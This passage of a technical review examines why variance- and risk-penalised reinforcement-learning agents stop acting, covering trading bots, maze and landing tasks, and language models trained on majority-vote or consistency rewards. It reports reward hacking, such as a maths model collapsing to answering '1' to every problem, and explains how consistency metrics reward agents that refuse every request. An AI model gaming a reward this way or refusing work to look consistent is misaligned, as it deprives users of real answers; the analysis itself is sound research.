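quantjourney concludes that the agents correctly found no exploitable pattern. The results of the tenth agent suggest a slightly different explanation. It held a position in 6.87% of about 5,000 periods, or roughly 340 of them, which fits 340 entries and 340 exits. At 0.02% each, those 680 changes cost at least 13.6%. Before fees, the agent had therefore gained about 8%, and it would have broken even at a fee of roughly 0.011%.

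That gain could easily be luck. The agent's reported Sharpe ratio implies that chance alone would typically move its total return by about 4.6 percentage points over the test period, so 8% is less than two standard errors from zero. There may still have been a weak signal that fees made worthless. The agents would be right to stay idle in either case, but a trader who paid lower fees would want to know which it was.

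quantjourney suggests rerunning the experiment without fees and checking whether any agent makes money. The profit check matters because, without fees, an agent loses nothing on average by trading on noise. quantjourney expects thousands of trades in such a run but reports no results from one.

This program would also make zero trades if it had learned nothing, because all its estimates start at zero and the code breaks ties in favour of the first action, which is to hold no position. An earlier test in the same post helps rule this out. On artificial prices that tended to return to their average, the agent held a position 22.6% of the time and gained 32.5% on new data, while holding the asset throughout lost 5.9%.

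That test was easy, however. When the artificial price was 3% away from its long-run average, it moved back by an average of 0.15% in the next period, fifteen times the experiment's 0.01% fee. An agent that can learn such a strong pattern might still miss one that barely covers the cost of trading.

### Penalties that left agents trading

Other agents have kept trading under an inventory penalty. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained market makers in three simulated markets. The first had only noise traders, who place orders at random. The second added tactical traders, who react to the current imbalance between buy and sell orders, and the third also included strategic traders, who follow a smoothed version of that imbalance.

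Each episode lasted ten minutes, with a decision every 30 seconds. The agent could place up to 2 lots at each decision in one version and 20 in another, where a lot is the smallest tradable quantity. The penalty was 0.01 for each lot held after each decision. These are the agents' cash flows per episode, divided by the maximum number of lots and excluding the penalty itself:

| Other traders | Maximum lots | Mean without penalty | Mean with penalty | Standard deviation without penalty | Standard deviation with penalty |
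|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2 | 7.95 | 6.03 | 8.20 | 2.81 |
| Noise | 20 | 5.35 | 4.66 | 2.39 | 1.41 |
| Noise and tactical | 2 | 9.55 | 9.11 | 3.05 | 2.20 |
| Noise and tactical | 20 | 5.72 | 5.68 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| All three | 2 | 9.05 | 8.55 | 3.55 | 2.40 |
| All three | 20 | 5.16 | 4.99 | 1.35 | 1.07 |

In the first row, the penalty cut the standard deviation by 66% and the mean by 24%. If the agent had simply shrunk every position, both would have fallen by the same percentage. In all six rows the standard deviation fell by a larger percentage than the mean, so the agents must have become steadier in some other way. When they held too much stock, for instance, they placed more sell orders. With the penalty on, they used almost all of their permitted lots.

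The agent in the first row still seems to have been more cautious than its reward required. With 20 decisions and a maximum of 2 lots, the penalty is 0.1 times the average inventory. The penalised agent kept its inventory to about one lot, so it scored about 5.9 after the penalty. The policy trained without a penalty would have scored that low only if it held about 20 lots on average. The largest possible average is 21, which requires trading 2 lots in the same direction at every decision. The penalised agent would almost certainly have earned more reward by copying that policy, so its training had probably settled on a suboptimal one.

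Cheridito and Weiss also set up the initial policy so that each of the eight ways of placing an order started with about 2.7 times the weight of placing none. They said this was to reduce the risk of a local optimum in which the agent never trades. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. The agents' steady activity may therefore be due to the starting policy as well as the reward.

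*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* compares a profit-only reward with one that adds ten terms, including penalties on volatility, drawdown and frequent trading. The full reward lowered turnover by 27% and raised the return from 27.8% to 57.1%. The agent still made 8,415 trades over three years of hourly prices, so it was far from idle. One intermediate reward produced more turnover than the profit-only reward and a return of only 12.2%. These figures come from one random seed and from the data used for training, so they are weak evidence about which penalties help.

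### Tests that separate the causes

The easiest test is to score a do-nothing policy and a few simple active policies before training, using the reward and data that the agent will face. If any active policy beats doing nothing, an agent that ends up idle has failed. If none does, idleness may be right, although a trained agent could still find a better strategy than the simple ones tested.

The do-nothing policy is also a useful check on other benchmarks. All ten bitcoin agents beat buying and holding, because bitcoin fell by 10.6% during the test. As quantjourney points out, that comparison is meaningless because nine of the ten never traded.

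A researcher can then remove the possible causes one at a time, retrain with several random seeds and see whether the agent starts to trade:

| Change | Result | Likely cause of the idleness |
|---|---|---|
| Set λ to zero | The agent trades and makes a profit after fees on new data | Stability term |
| Set fees to zero | The agent trades and makes a profit on new data | Trading costs |
| Set both to zero | The agent stays idle or only breaks even | No usable signal, or failed training |
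| Add a known signal | The agent stays idle although trading would pay | Failed training |

Two causes can combine to stop trading. For example, a fee might halve the expected gain, and the penalty might then rule out even the smallest position the agent can take. Removing either the fee or the penalty would restart trading.

If the agent trained at λ = 0 makes a profit after proportional fees and can take positions of any size, a scaled-down copy of its policy will beat doing nothing under any variance penalty. Complete idleness at the original λ is then a training failure, unless a fixed cost or a minimum position rules out small trades. The researcher can confirm this by checking whether the scaled-down copy scores higher than doing nothing on the original reward.

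Sweeping λ gives more information than just setting it to zero. Under a variance penalty, exposure should stay at its limit while λ is small, then halve each time λ doubles. If exposure suddenly drops to zero, the researcher can check for a fixed cost, a minimum position or a penalty on the standard deviation, each of which predicts a particular threshold. A drop far from any predicted threshold, or at a λ that varies between seeds, suggests a training problem. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) does a similar sweep for a market maker, varying an inventory-penalty factor from 0 to 100 and plotting how much stock the agent buys and sells at each value.

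The most informative test is to plant a signal whose value the researcher knows. Suppose the agent can bet any amount at even odds, and each bet wins 60% of the time. A bet of 1 unit has a mean gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Its squared gain is always 1, so its variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. At λ = 1, the best exposure is

w* = 0.2 / (2 × 1 × 0.96) ≈ 0.10

An agent that bets 0.05 still gets about three-quarters of the best possible score, so a modest shortfall is no cause for concern. An agent that bets 0.01 gets only 18% of the best score, and one that never bets gets nothing. An agent that far below the optimum has failed to learn. The penalty doesn't explain the gap, because the calculation already includes it. Fees are just as easy to include. A fee of 0.05 per unit lowers the best exposure to about 0.08, and a fee of 0.2 lowers it to zero.

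The calculation must use the same variance as the reward. If an episode consists of 100 independent bets and the penalty applies to the variance of their total, the optimum stays at 0.10, because the mean and the variance are both 100 times larger. If the reward is the average gain per bet minus the variance of that average, the optimum is about 10, so an agent with an exposure limit of 1 should always bet the maximum.

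The planted signal should also come in several strengths, including some close to the cost of trading. If the bet wins only 51% of the time, its mean gain is 0.02 and the best exposure at λ = 1 is 0.01. That same exposure showed a failure to learn in the 60% game. Weak signals also take much longer to detect. Distinguishing the game from a fair coin at two standard errors takes about 100 bets at 60%, but about 10,000 at 51%. An agent that has seen only 1,000 bets at 51% may stay idle because it has too little data.

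## What do variance-averse agents do in control and navigation tasks?

Variance-averse agents have stayed away from the goal, waited next to it and headed straight for an obstacle. Some of these policies were the best response to the reward, and others came from training that got stuck. Such failures are easier to recognise in a small maze, where the best route is usually obvious, than in a real market, where nobody knows the best strategy. The outcome depends partly on which variance the designer penalises.

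### Steady totals and steady steps

Unlike return variance, reward volatility measures how much rewards vary within an episode. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for settings such as trading desks, where managers check results every day and a predictable year-end total is not enough.

In one example, an agent chooses between two fixed paths on which losses alternate with gains. The losses are 1 point on the first path and 10 points on the second. Both paths have zero return variance, but the second has much higher reward volatility. If the second path has a slightly higher return, an agent with a return-variance penalty always takes it, while an agent with a reward-volatility penalty takes the first path once λ is large enough.

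Bisi and colleagues also prove that low reward volatility guarantees low return variance:

return variance ≤ reward volatility / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to one that arrives a step earlier. The return multiplied by (1 − γ) is a weighted average of the single-step rewards. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this weighted average can't vary more than the rewards do.

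The bound can be very loose. At γ = 0.99, it allows the return variance to be 10,000 times the reward volatility, which happens only if all the rewards in an episode rise and fall together. Low return variance also doesn't guarantee low reward volatility, since the total can be steady even when the rewards at individual steps vary widely.

In a simulated portfolio, agents trained to reduce reward volatility achieved almost the same trade-off between mean and return variance as agents trained to reduce return variance directly. In another test, agents traded the S&P 500 on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019, and the new method beat one that applied an exponential formula to each reward and became unstable at high risk aversion. The most risk-averse agents had both low returns and low volatility. The main results do not show how much these agents traded, so they may have traded selectively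 or hardly at all.

A preference for even rewards can make an agent take more risk. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* describes a two-step task in which the rewards always add up to 1. The agent chooses a number a, and its first reward is random, with mean a and standard deviation a. The second reward is whatever remains. At a = 0 the rewards are certain, 0 and then 1. But the reward volatility over the two steps is

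2a² + 2(a − ½)²

This is 0.5 at a = 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.25 at a = ¼. The agent should therefore trade two certain rewards for two random ones, because the random ones are more even on average.

The same paper shows the problem in a realistic task, where a trader must sell a million shares within five days. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the trader to price changes. A very risk-averse trader should sell everything at once, but the agents trained on reward volatility never did this, no matter how risk-averse they were.

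In the paper's price model, an immediate sale costs a certain $2.6 million, all on the first day. Selling in five equal daily parts costs about $0.7 million on average, but the total is uncertain. If each day's sale happens at the start of the day, the standard deviation of the daily results is about $1.0 million for the immediate sale and $0.5 million for the gradual one. The immediate sale is therefore riskier as measured by reward volatility, even though its total cost is certain.

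To correct this, the paper compares each reward with the average reward at the same step of other episodes, so a predictable schedule carries no penalty even if it is very uneven. With this measure, which the paper calls inhomogeneous reward volatility, the most risk-averse agents sold everything in one step.

### When reaching the goal counts as a risk

In many navigation tasks, the agent receives most of its reward when it reaches the goal, so a penalty on reward volatility can discourage it from getting there.

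The maze used by Luo and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and the safe route always gives the same total, so its return variance is zero. Its reward volatility, however, is 10 if the goal gives 10 points and about 36.4 if it gives 20. These figures imply a route of 11 steps. An agent that wanders without reaching the goal or the one square with random rewards gets −1 at every step, so its reward volatility is zero.

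Suppose the goal pays R and we score each policy by its mean reward per step minus λ times its reward volatility. The safe route has a mean of (R − 10)/11 and a volatility of 10(R + 1)²/121, while wandering scores −1. Wandering is therefore better when

λ > 1.1 / (R + 1)

The threshold is about 0.052 for a goal worth 20 points and 0.027 for one worth 40. A λ between these values could explain why the reward-volatility method found the safe route at 20 points but failed at 40.

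Luo and colleagues focus on how the algorithm applies the penalty. It replaces each reward r with

r − λr² + 2λry

where y is the agent's current average reward per step. Before the agent has found the goal, y is about −1. At λ = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, while an ordinary move still costs only about 0.9. Luo and colleagues report that this change kept the agent from reaching the goal in their experiments.

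The reward-volatility method failed in a similar way with a simulated spacecraft, which earned 100 points for coming to rest on the ground. Landing on the right side added a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 90, so a risk-averse agent should have landed on the left. The method never learned to land, because the squared term again made the reward for success negative.

Methods that penalised return variance did badly too. One learned to land partway through training and then lost the ability. Luo and colleagues again blame the squaring of large returns. Their method, based on the Gini deviation, earned about as much as an agent trained without a penalty and landed on the left more often.

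Two other tasks separate risk aversion from inactivity particularly well. Simulated robots received random rewards that became steadier the farther they moved forward, so a robot had to keep moving to reduce its risk. Only the robots trained with the Gini deviation clearly tended to do so. The reward-volatility method worked in tasks where the noise was confined to one region, because the robot could lower its risk just by staying out of it.

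### Certain rewards that look risky

Penalising return variance instead does not always solve the problem. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is placed at random in one of two equally likely states at each step, regardless of its actions. The agent knows its state and the exact reward each action will give.

| Policy | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Mean per step | Variance per step |
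|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the larger reward | 4 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Accept less in state 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The policy that takes the larger reward never receives less than the other policy. But it scores 7 − 9λ per step and the other scores 6 − 4λ, so the first policy scores lower whenever λ is above 0.2. To maximize its score, the agent must then give up 2 points of reward each time it reaches the better state, although neither action involves any risk.

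Vadori and colleagues propose penalising only surprises. They subtract from each reward the amount the agent could have expected, given its current state and action, and measure the variation in what remains, which they call the chaotic variation. In the two-state example, the chaotic variation is zero for every policy, so the agent takes the larger reward at any λ.

Another experiment tested the idea on an agent that could buy up to five units of two assets. One paid a known interest rate that changed with the state of the market, and the other paid the same rate plus a random amount. As risk aversion increased, the agent with the chaotic penalty moved its money into the safe asset, while the agent with the ordinary variance penalty gradually stopped buying either one.

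The ordinary penalty counted changes in the interest rate as risk, even though the agent always knew the rate before it invested. Because the agent could buy only whole units, a large enough penalty stopped it from buying even one. Any minimum position would have the same effect.

Agents under the chaotic penalty still avoided danger. In a small grid world, a robot moved in a random direction half the time, and more risk-averse robots kept farther from a square that deducted 20 points. They accepted a loss of 6 points to avoid walking next to it.

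But the measure can miss serious risks. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, and one step later it receives a reward of +10 in one room or −10 in the other. The agent already knows which reward is coming, so the chaotic variation is zero. If the agent received the reward on entering the room, the measure would fully count the variation from the same coin toss. A designer who uses this measure therefore has to make sure that the reward arrives when the agent learns the outcome.

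Vadori and colleagues also cite Mannor and Tsitsiklis, who observed in 2011 that an agent with unexpectedly large rewards may seek losses to bring its total back towards the average. If the average total is m, an episode with total G contributes

G − λ(G − m)²

to the score. This falls once G is more than 1/(2λ) above the average. At λ = 0.5, an agent that is already 1 point ahead should turn down any further gain.

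### Waiting beside the goal

Inhomogeneous reward volatility, which worked well for selling shares, produced stranger behaviour in a grid world. The agent could move in eight directions, and 8% of the time a random move replaced its choice. The reward was −1 for each ordinary step, +35 for reaching the goal and −35 for hitting an obstacle. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, hit an obstacle or took its 35th step.

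*Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* calculated the policies by solving the decision problem directly, without training a neural network. The odd behaviour is therefore much more likely to be the best response to the reward than a failure to learn.

An agent with little risk aversion took the shortest route, through a narrow and dangerous gap between obstacles, and reached the goal on its fourth move. With moderate risk aversion, the agent went through the same gap but made two unnecessary moves when it was next to the goal, so it entered on its sixth move.

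The delay makes success more predictable at a given step. A random move replaces the agent's choice 8% of the time but matches it one time in eight, so each move goes as planned with a probability of 93%. All four moves go as planned for about 75% of agents. If the other 25% are still walking at that point, the reward on the fourth step is +35 for the first group and −1 for the second, a variance of about 243.

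Waiting until the sixth step gives the delayed agents time to catch up. If 90% of them then enter the goal together, the variance on that step is only about 117. The two extra moves lose 2 points, so waiting is better when λ exceeds roughly 0.016. This estimate ignores collisions and agents that finish later, but it explains why an agent would pass up 35 points that it could almost certainly get.

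At very high risk aversion, the calculated policy headed for an obstacle immediately, to take the loss of 35 points and end the episode. If the agent had stayed near the edges, away from the obstacles, until time ran out, it would also have lost 35 points, and random moves could still have pushed it into an obstacle.

The paper defends this as reasonable, but the argument depends on the layout. Suppose the agent stands next to one obstacle, which only one of the eight moves would hit. If it aims for the obstacle, its total volatility is about 80, mostly from the 7% chance of missing on the first try. If it stays beside the obstacle for the whole episode, with a 1% chance of a collision at each step, its volatility is about 340, so failing quickly is much steadier. But if the grid has room to stay at least two squares from every obstacle, wandering there would be steadier still.

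Designers often penalize each step to discourage idleness. Here the penalty made waiting as bad as failing, so a very risk-averse agent had no reason to wait, but it still had no reason to seek the goal.

The paper tests two fixes. The first reduces the penalty on unusually large gains. With this change, the agent took a longer, safer route at some settings, but at others it still made pointless moves before finishing. The second uses an exponential formula that always values a larger gain more highly. This removed some of the detours, but at one setting the agent still waited beside the goal.

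Another possible repair would let the agent save part of a reward and collect it later, so it would not have to delay reaching the goal. The exact calculation would be too large, and even without the repair, the paper's neural-network method did not find the small gains from waiting. Imperfect training can therefore make a flaw in the reward hard to see, and a better learning algorithm might bring the delays back.

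### Giving up before learning

Training can also leave an agent idle even when a skilled agent would score higher by acting. Suppose a success earns 2 points, a failure loses 1 and λ = 0.5. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its reward has mean 3p − 1 and variance 9p(1 − p).

| Success rate | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.81 | −1.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.6 |
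| 80% | 1.4 | 1.44 | 0.68 |

An agent that doesn't attempt the task scores zero. Learning to succeed 80% of the time would earn a higher score, but an agent that starts at 10% scores below zero, so it can immediately improve its score by giving up. It then gets no more practice and doesn't learn to succeed more often.

Even without the penalty, the unskilled agent would lose 0.7 points per attempt and would need a success rate above one-third to make trying worthwhile. The penalty raises that threshold to two-thirds.

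An idle agent may stay idle even after it is given the skill to do the task. Suppose it can now succeed 80% of the time but attempts the task in only 10% of episodes. Its mean is 0.14 and its variance is 0.32, so its score is −0.02, lower than if it never tried. The score is low because the variance now includes the difference between episodes in which the agent tries and episodes in which it doesn't. The agent would have to try in more than 31% of episodes to score higher than it would by doing nothing. An algorithm that makes small changes to the policy would therefore tend to push the skilled agent back to inactivity.

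A designer could start with λ = 0 and increase it gradually. In this example, the agent would also need practice without the charge for failure, or a rule that forced it to keep trying, until it succeeded more than a third of the time. Raising λ to 0.5 before the success rate passed two-thirds would make quitting the better choice again.

In *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect of penalty size. Their agent had to cross four connected rooms to reach a goal worth 50 points. One patch of floor gave random rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8. With a well-chosen penalty on return variance, the agent avoided the patch by taking another doorway and earned about as much as an agent without a penalty. With very large penalties, it explored less and performed worse.

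The well-chosen penalty came from a search that picked the settings with the highest mean return and used variance only to break ties. That rule would reject an idle policy whenever another policy had a higher mean return. The detour also reduced the return only a little, because the only loss from each extra step was a 1% discount, so ten more steps would reduce the value of the goal by about 10%.

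### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identified a related problem in training on worst-case results. They used the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. Unlike variance, CVaR does not penalise good luck, but the usual way of training on it ignores most successful episodes.

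In one maze task, the agent earned 16 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short route passed through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard took a random number of points, averaging 32. This route had the best average return, but in its worst 5% of episodes the guard's deduction alone averaged about 76 points, so the longer route had the better CVaR.

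The standard algorithm collected 400 episodes at a time and learned only from the worst 20. During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but none of those were among the worst 20. In most updates, all 20 were episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal, each with a return of exactly −32.

The algorithm weights each of these episodes by how far its return falls below the cut-off for the worst 5%. Since the cut-off was also −32, every weight was zero and the policy did not change. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". It is a failure of training, because any agent that reached the goal by the long route scored far better than −32.

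Collecting more episodes does not help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if tied failures make up a larger fraction of episodes than the fraction used for training, the chance of escape shrinks exponentially as the batch grows. If a quarter of episodes are tied, each batch has 400 episodes, and training uses the worst 5%, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

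Their remedy starts training with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the agent can learn from its successes. The simulator also produces difficult conditions, such as mazes with a guard, more often. Gradual narrowing alone taught the agent the short, risky route, and harder conditions alone left it stuck. With both, it learned the long route.

Starting from a policy trained on average return also led the agent to the short route. Adding risk aversion late in training can therefore fix inactivity but lose the caution that the penalty was meant to produce.

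In a driving simulation, the standard method kept the car too far behind the vehicle it was following. It did worse than a method that ignored risk, even in the worst 1% of episodes, which it was meant to improve. The combined method reduced the cost in those episodes by 28%. In a server-management task, the standard method kept eight servers running constantly, while the combined method normally used five and added more when demand rose. However, the combined method works only if the designer can control some of the training conditions, which is easier in a simulator than on a real road.

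*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that many analyses still overlook the vanishing updates because they assume that returns vary continuously, without exact ties. It describes a 2024 method that combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one and works mainly when the cautious and the ordinary agent should act alike in most situations. Other methods convert the worst-case objective into per-step rewards, so the algorithm can learn from every episode, including the successful ones.

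## What happens when language-model agents are rewarded for consistency?

A language-model agent that books a flight or answers a maths question usually either succeeds or fails. A penalty on inconsistent results can make such an agent give up before it has learned the task, as some agents did in control tasks. Some designers instead reward a model when its answers agree with one another, which can teach it to repeat the same wrong answer.

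### The success-rate trap

If an agent scores 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing, and passes with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p). This is zero whether the agent always passes or always fails.

With a variance penalty, the agent's reward is

reward = p − λp(1 − p)

The slope of this reward is 1 − λ + 2λp, so raising p lowers the reward whenever

p < (λ − 1) / (2λ)

The threshold is 25% at λ = 2, 33% at λ = 3 and 45% at λ = 10. It never reaches 50%, and there is no trap if λ is 1 or less. At λ = 3 the rewards are:

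| Success rate | Reward at λ = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.17 |
| 33% | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.25 |
| 67% | 0 |
| 100% | 1 |

The reward is highest for an agent that always succeeds, but training would push an agent that starts with a 10% success rate towards refusing every request. Once the success rate is above a third, small improvements raise the reward, although it stays negative until the success rate reaches two-thirds.

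When an agent trains on many tasks, the result can depend on whether the designer calculates the variance for each task or for all outcomes together. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on five tasks and 60% of the time on five others, and training can change each rate separately. With a separate penalty for each task at λ = 3, training in small steps lowers the first five rates to zero and raises the other five to 100%. Average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, so a designer who watches only the average would see progress even though the agent now fails half its tasks every time. If the designer pools the outcomes, the overall success rate of 40% is above the threshold, so improving on any task raises the reward.

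### Measuring consistency apart from success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* runs each task several times and measures outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1 on this measure. Adding the measure to accuracy with equal weight would give the reward above with λ = 4, plus a constant. An agent that always failed would then get the same reward as one that succeeded 75% of the time.

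The paper deliberately measures consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one that has a 60% chance on every task, because its users can learn which tasks to give it. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task, using general-assistant questions and simulated customer-service requests. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The paper attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that weak models fail the hard tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

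The paper's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out accuracy. Robustness compares accuracy under disturbances, such as tool failures, with normal accuracy, so it is undefined (0/0) for an agent that never succeeds. But an agent could score close to 1 on all three parts by solving one easy task every time, giving up in the same way on all the others, and correctly predicting each result. The paper suggests using its metrics as targets for improvement but warns that developers could game them. A developer who followed the suggestion would need to keep accuracy in the objective.

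The same caution applies to Rath's Agent Stability Index, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes. Its four consistency measures cover the similarity of outputs, the stability of decision paths, the calibration of confidence and the order of tool use. An agent that gave every user the same refusal should score well on at least three of them.

A measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts, avoids this problem. An agent that always fails scores zero, and a higher success rate always raises the score. If an agent succeeds c times in n trials, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials, for which the estimate at k = 8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

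*AgentWorld* interprets pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimate is right on average but very noisy with only ten trials, since 9 successes would give 20% and 10 would give 100%. Pass^8 would also be nearly useless as a training reward for a weak agent, because an agent with a 20% success rate would succeed eight times in a row only about once in 390,000 tries.

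### Agreement between answers

A program can check whether a model's answers agree without knowing which answer is right. Agreement is therefore cheap to measure, but it differs from the stability of the outcome. The table compares five models on a single question, measuring agreement as the chance that two answers match:

| What the model answers | Success rate | Outcome variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
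| Always the right answer | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| One of 100 wrong answers at random | 0% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong answer | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one of 50 wrong answers | 50% | 0.25 | 0.255 |

The third model's reward is always zero, and so perfectly stable, but its answers almost never agree. Reward stability and answer agreement measure the same thing only when a question has two possible answers. Agreement is then 1 − 2p(1 − p), which falls until p reaches 50% and then rises. It is the same for always failing as for always succeeding, whereas the reward p − λp(1 − p) is higher for always succeeding.

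Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned agreement into a training reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without the correct answers:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. The program takes 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it does not.
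4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model built for mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard US school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of 500 maths problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Agreement is a useful signal when the most common answer is usually right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters its other answers widely, the reward favours the right answer, and training can push its probability towards 100%. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, training pushes the probability of the right answer towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives this result for a model trained on one question, where the probability of the most common answer converges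 to 1 whether or not it is correct.

On that account, accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right at the start. Zuo and colleagues' models did exceed it, in one case by more than 20 percentage points, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others. Results from a smaller model suggest that part of the gain may come from learning to finish with a clear answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, that model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), close to the limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%.

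Zuo and colleagues also explain why the method worked on the AIME, where the most common answer was initially right for only 37% of questions. Even then, 92% of the rewards were correct, because most responses were wrong in different ways and rightly received zero, an effect they call a "Lucky Hit".

The 92% overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up 17% of responses, while 5% of responses are right. The program then gives the correct reward to 78% of responses, but every reward of 1 goes to that wrong answer. Training on that question makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The benefit of training has to come from questions where the most common answer is right.

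Sampling can also cause errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases where another answer happens to win in a small sample. If the right answer has a 40% chance and one wrong answer has 35%, a vote among 16 responses picks the wrong one about 40% of the time. With 64 responses, this falls to about a third. More samples would eventually fix this sampling error, but they cannot help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

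### From better answers to one answer

The majority-vote reward has a much simpler solution than learning mathematics. If a model answers "1" to every question, "1" is always the most common answer, so every response earns the maximum reward. A model that always answered correctly would earn the same reward. Like forecasting 50% for every event, always answering "1" earns a steady score but gives users no information.

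Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this solution in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style maths problems, and tested it on other competitions. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. It peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model produced incoherent text followed by the answer "1" for every problem.

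At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the data. The majority-vote reward jumped just as test accuracy fell, so the training algorithm was succeeding at its objective, and the constant answer was a best response to the reward. It was also hard to train away, because the algorithm learns by comparing responses to the same question, and when they all agree, they receive the same reward and provide no learning signal.

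The collapse depended on the training data. A larger model from a different generation also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on an easier set of problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the 7B model on only the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, its repeated answers to nearly every question came to agree, but it kept its accuracy. They suggest that with so few questions the model quickly reaches full agreement on each, and training stops changing it. With a large data set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its answers differ, so it can gain more reward by learning a shortcut that works for all of them.

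The damage may be limited to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed under a majority-vote reward still wrote mostly orderly reasoning, then inserted a wrong but consistent answer. The models scored similarly on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote incoherent text instead, so the extent of the damage seems to vary.

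### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three safeguards. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the data was enough to find the peak, but the training method was meant to work without known answers.

In another experiment, the original model's majority answers served as fixed labels throughout training. This removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question. If the fixed label is "1" on 2% of questions, a model that always answers "1" receives an average reward of 0.02, instead of the 1 it would receive with moving labels. Training was stable, and accuracy was comparable to the moving-label method's peak. However, a label that is wrong at the start stays wrong.

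Shafayat and colleagues' remaining safeguard was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how often the original model's answers agreed with one another. The model did not collapse in three passes over this subset, which took about as many steps as one pass over the full set. Its reward quickly reached about 0.9, so it had little left to gain from increasing agreement. They caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

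Another approach is to reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a model that chooses among n answers, with a term of weight c that pulls the answers towards equal probability. For n = 10, the model settles on one leading answer if c is below 0.1. If c is above about 0.28, it ends up giving all ten answers equally often, which erases whatever it had learned. Between those values, the result depends on the model's starting point, and a smaller c is enough to prevent collapse if the designer applies it before one answer dominates.

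Hwang and Hwang also prove that a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. In an experiment on maths problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse. It made the model more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. The bonus is therefore worthwhile only if another method can pick out the correct answer.

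*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software tools to test answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose its reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) keeps voting but accepts the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and it also labels some answers as wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that refined voting still bases the reward on the model's own answers. A tool check is the stronger remedy where one is available, because the model cannot pass it just by agreeing with itself.

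### Language models that trade

There is no evidence that a Sharpe-type reward makes a language model trade less. A direct test would train the same model once on returns and once on the Sharpe ratio, then compare the two versions' exposure. Recent work on language-model traders addresses parts of the question but does not report this comparison.

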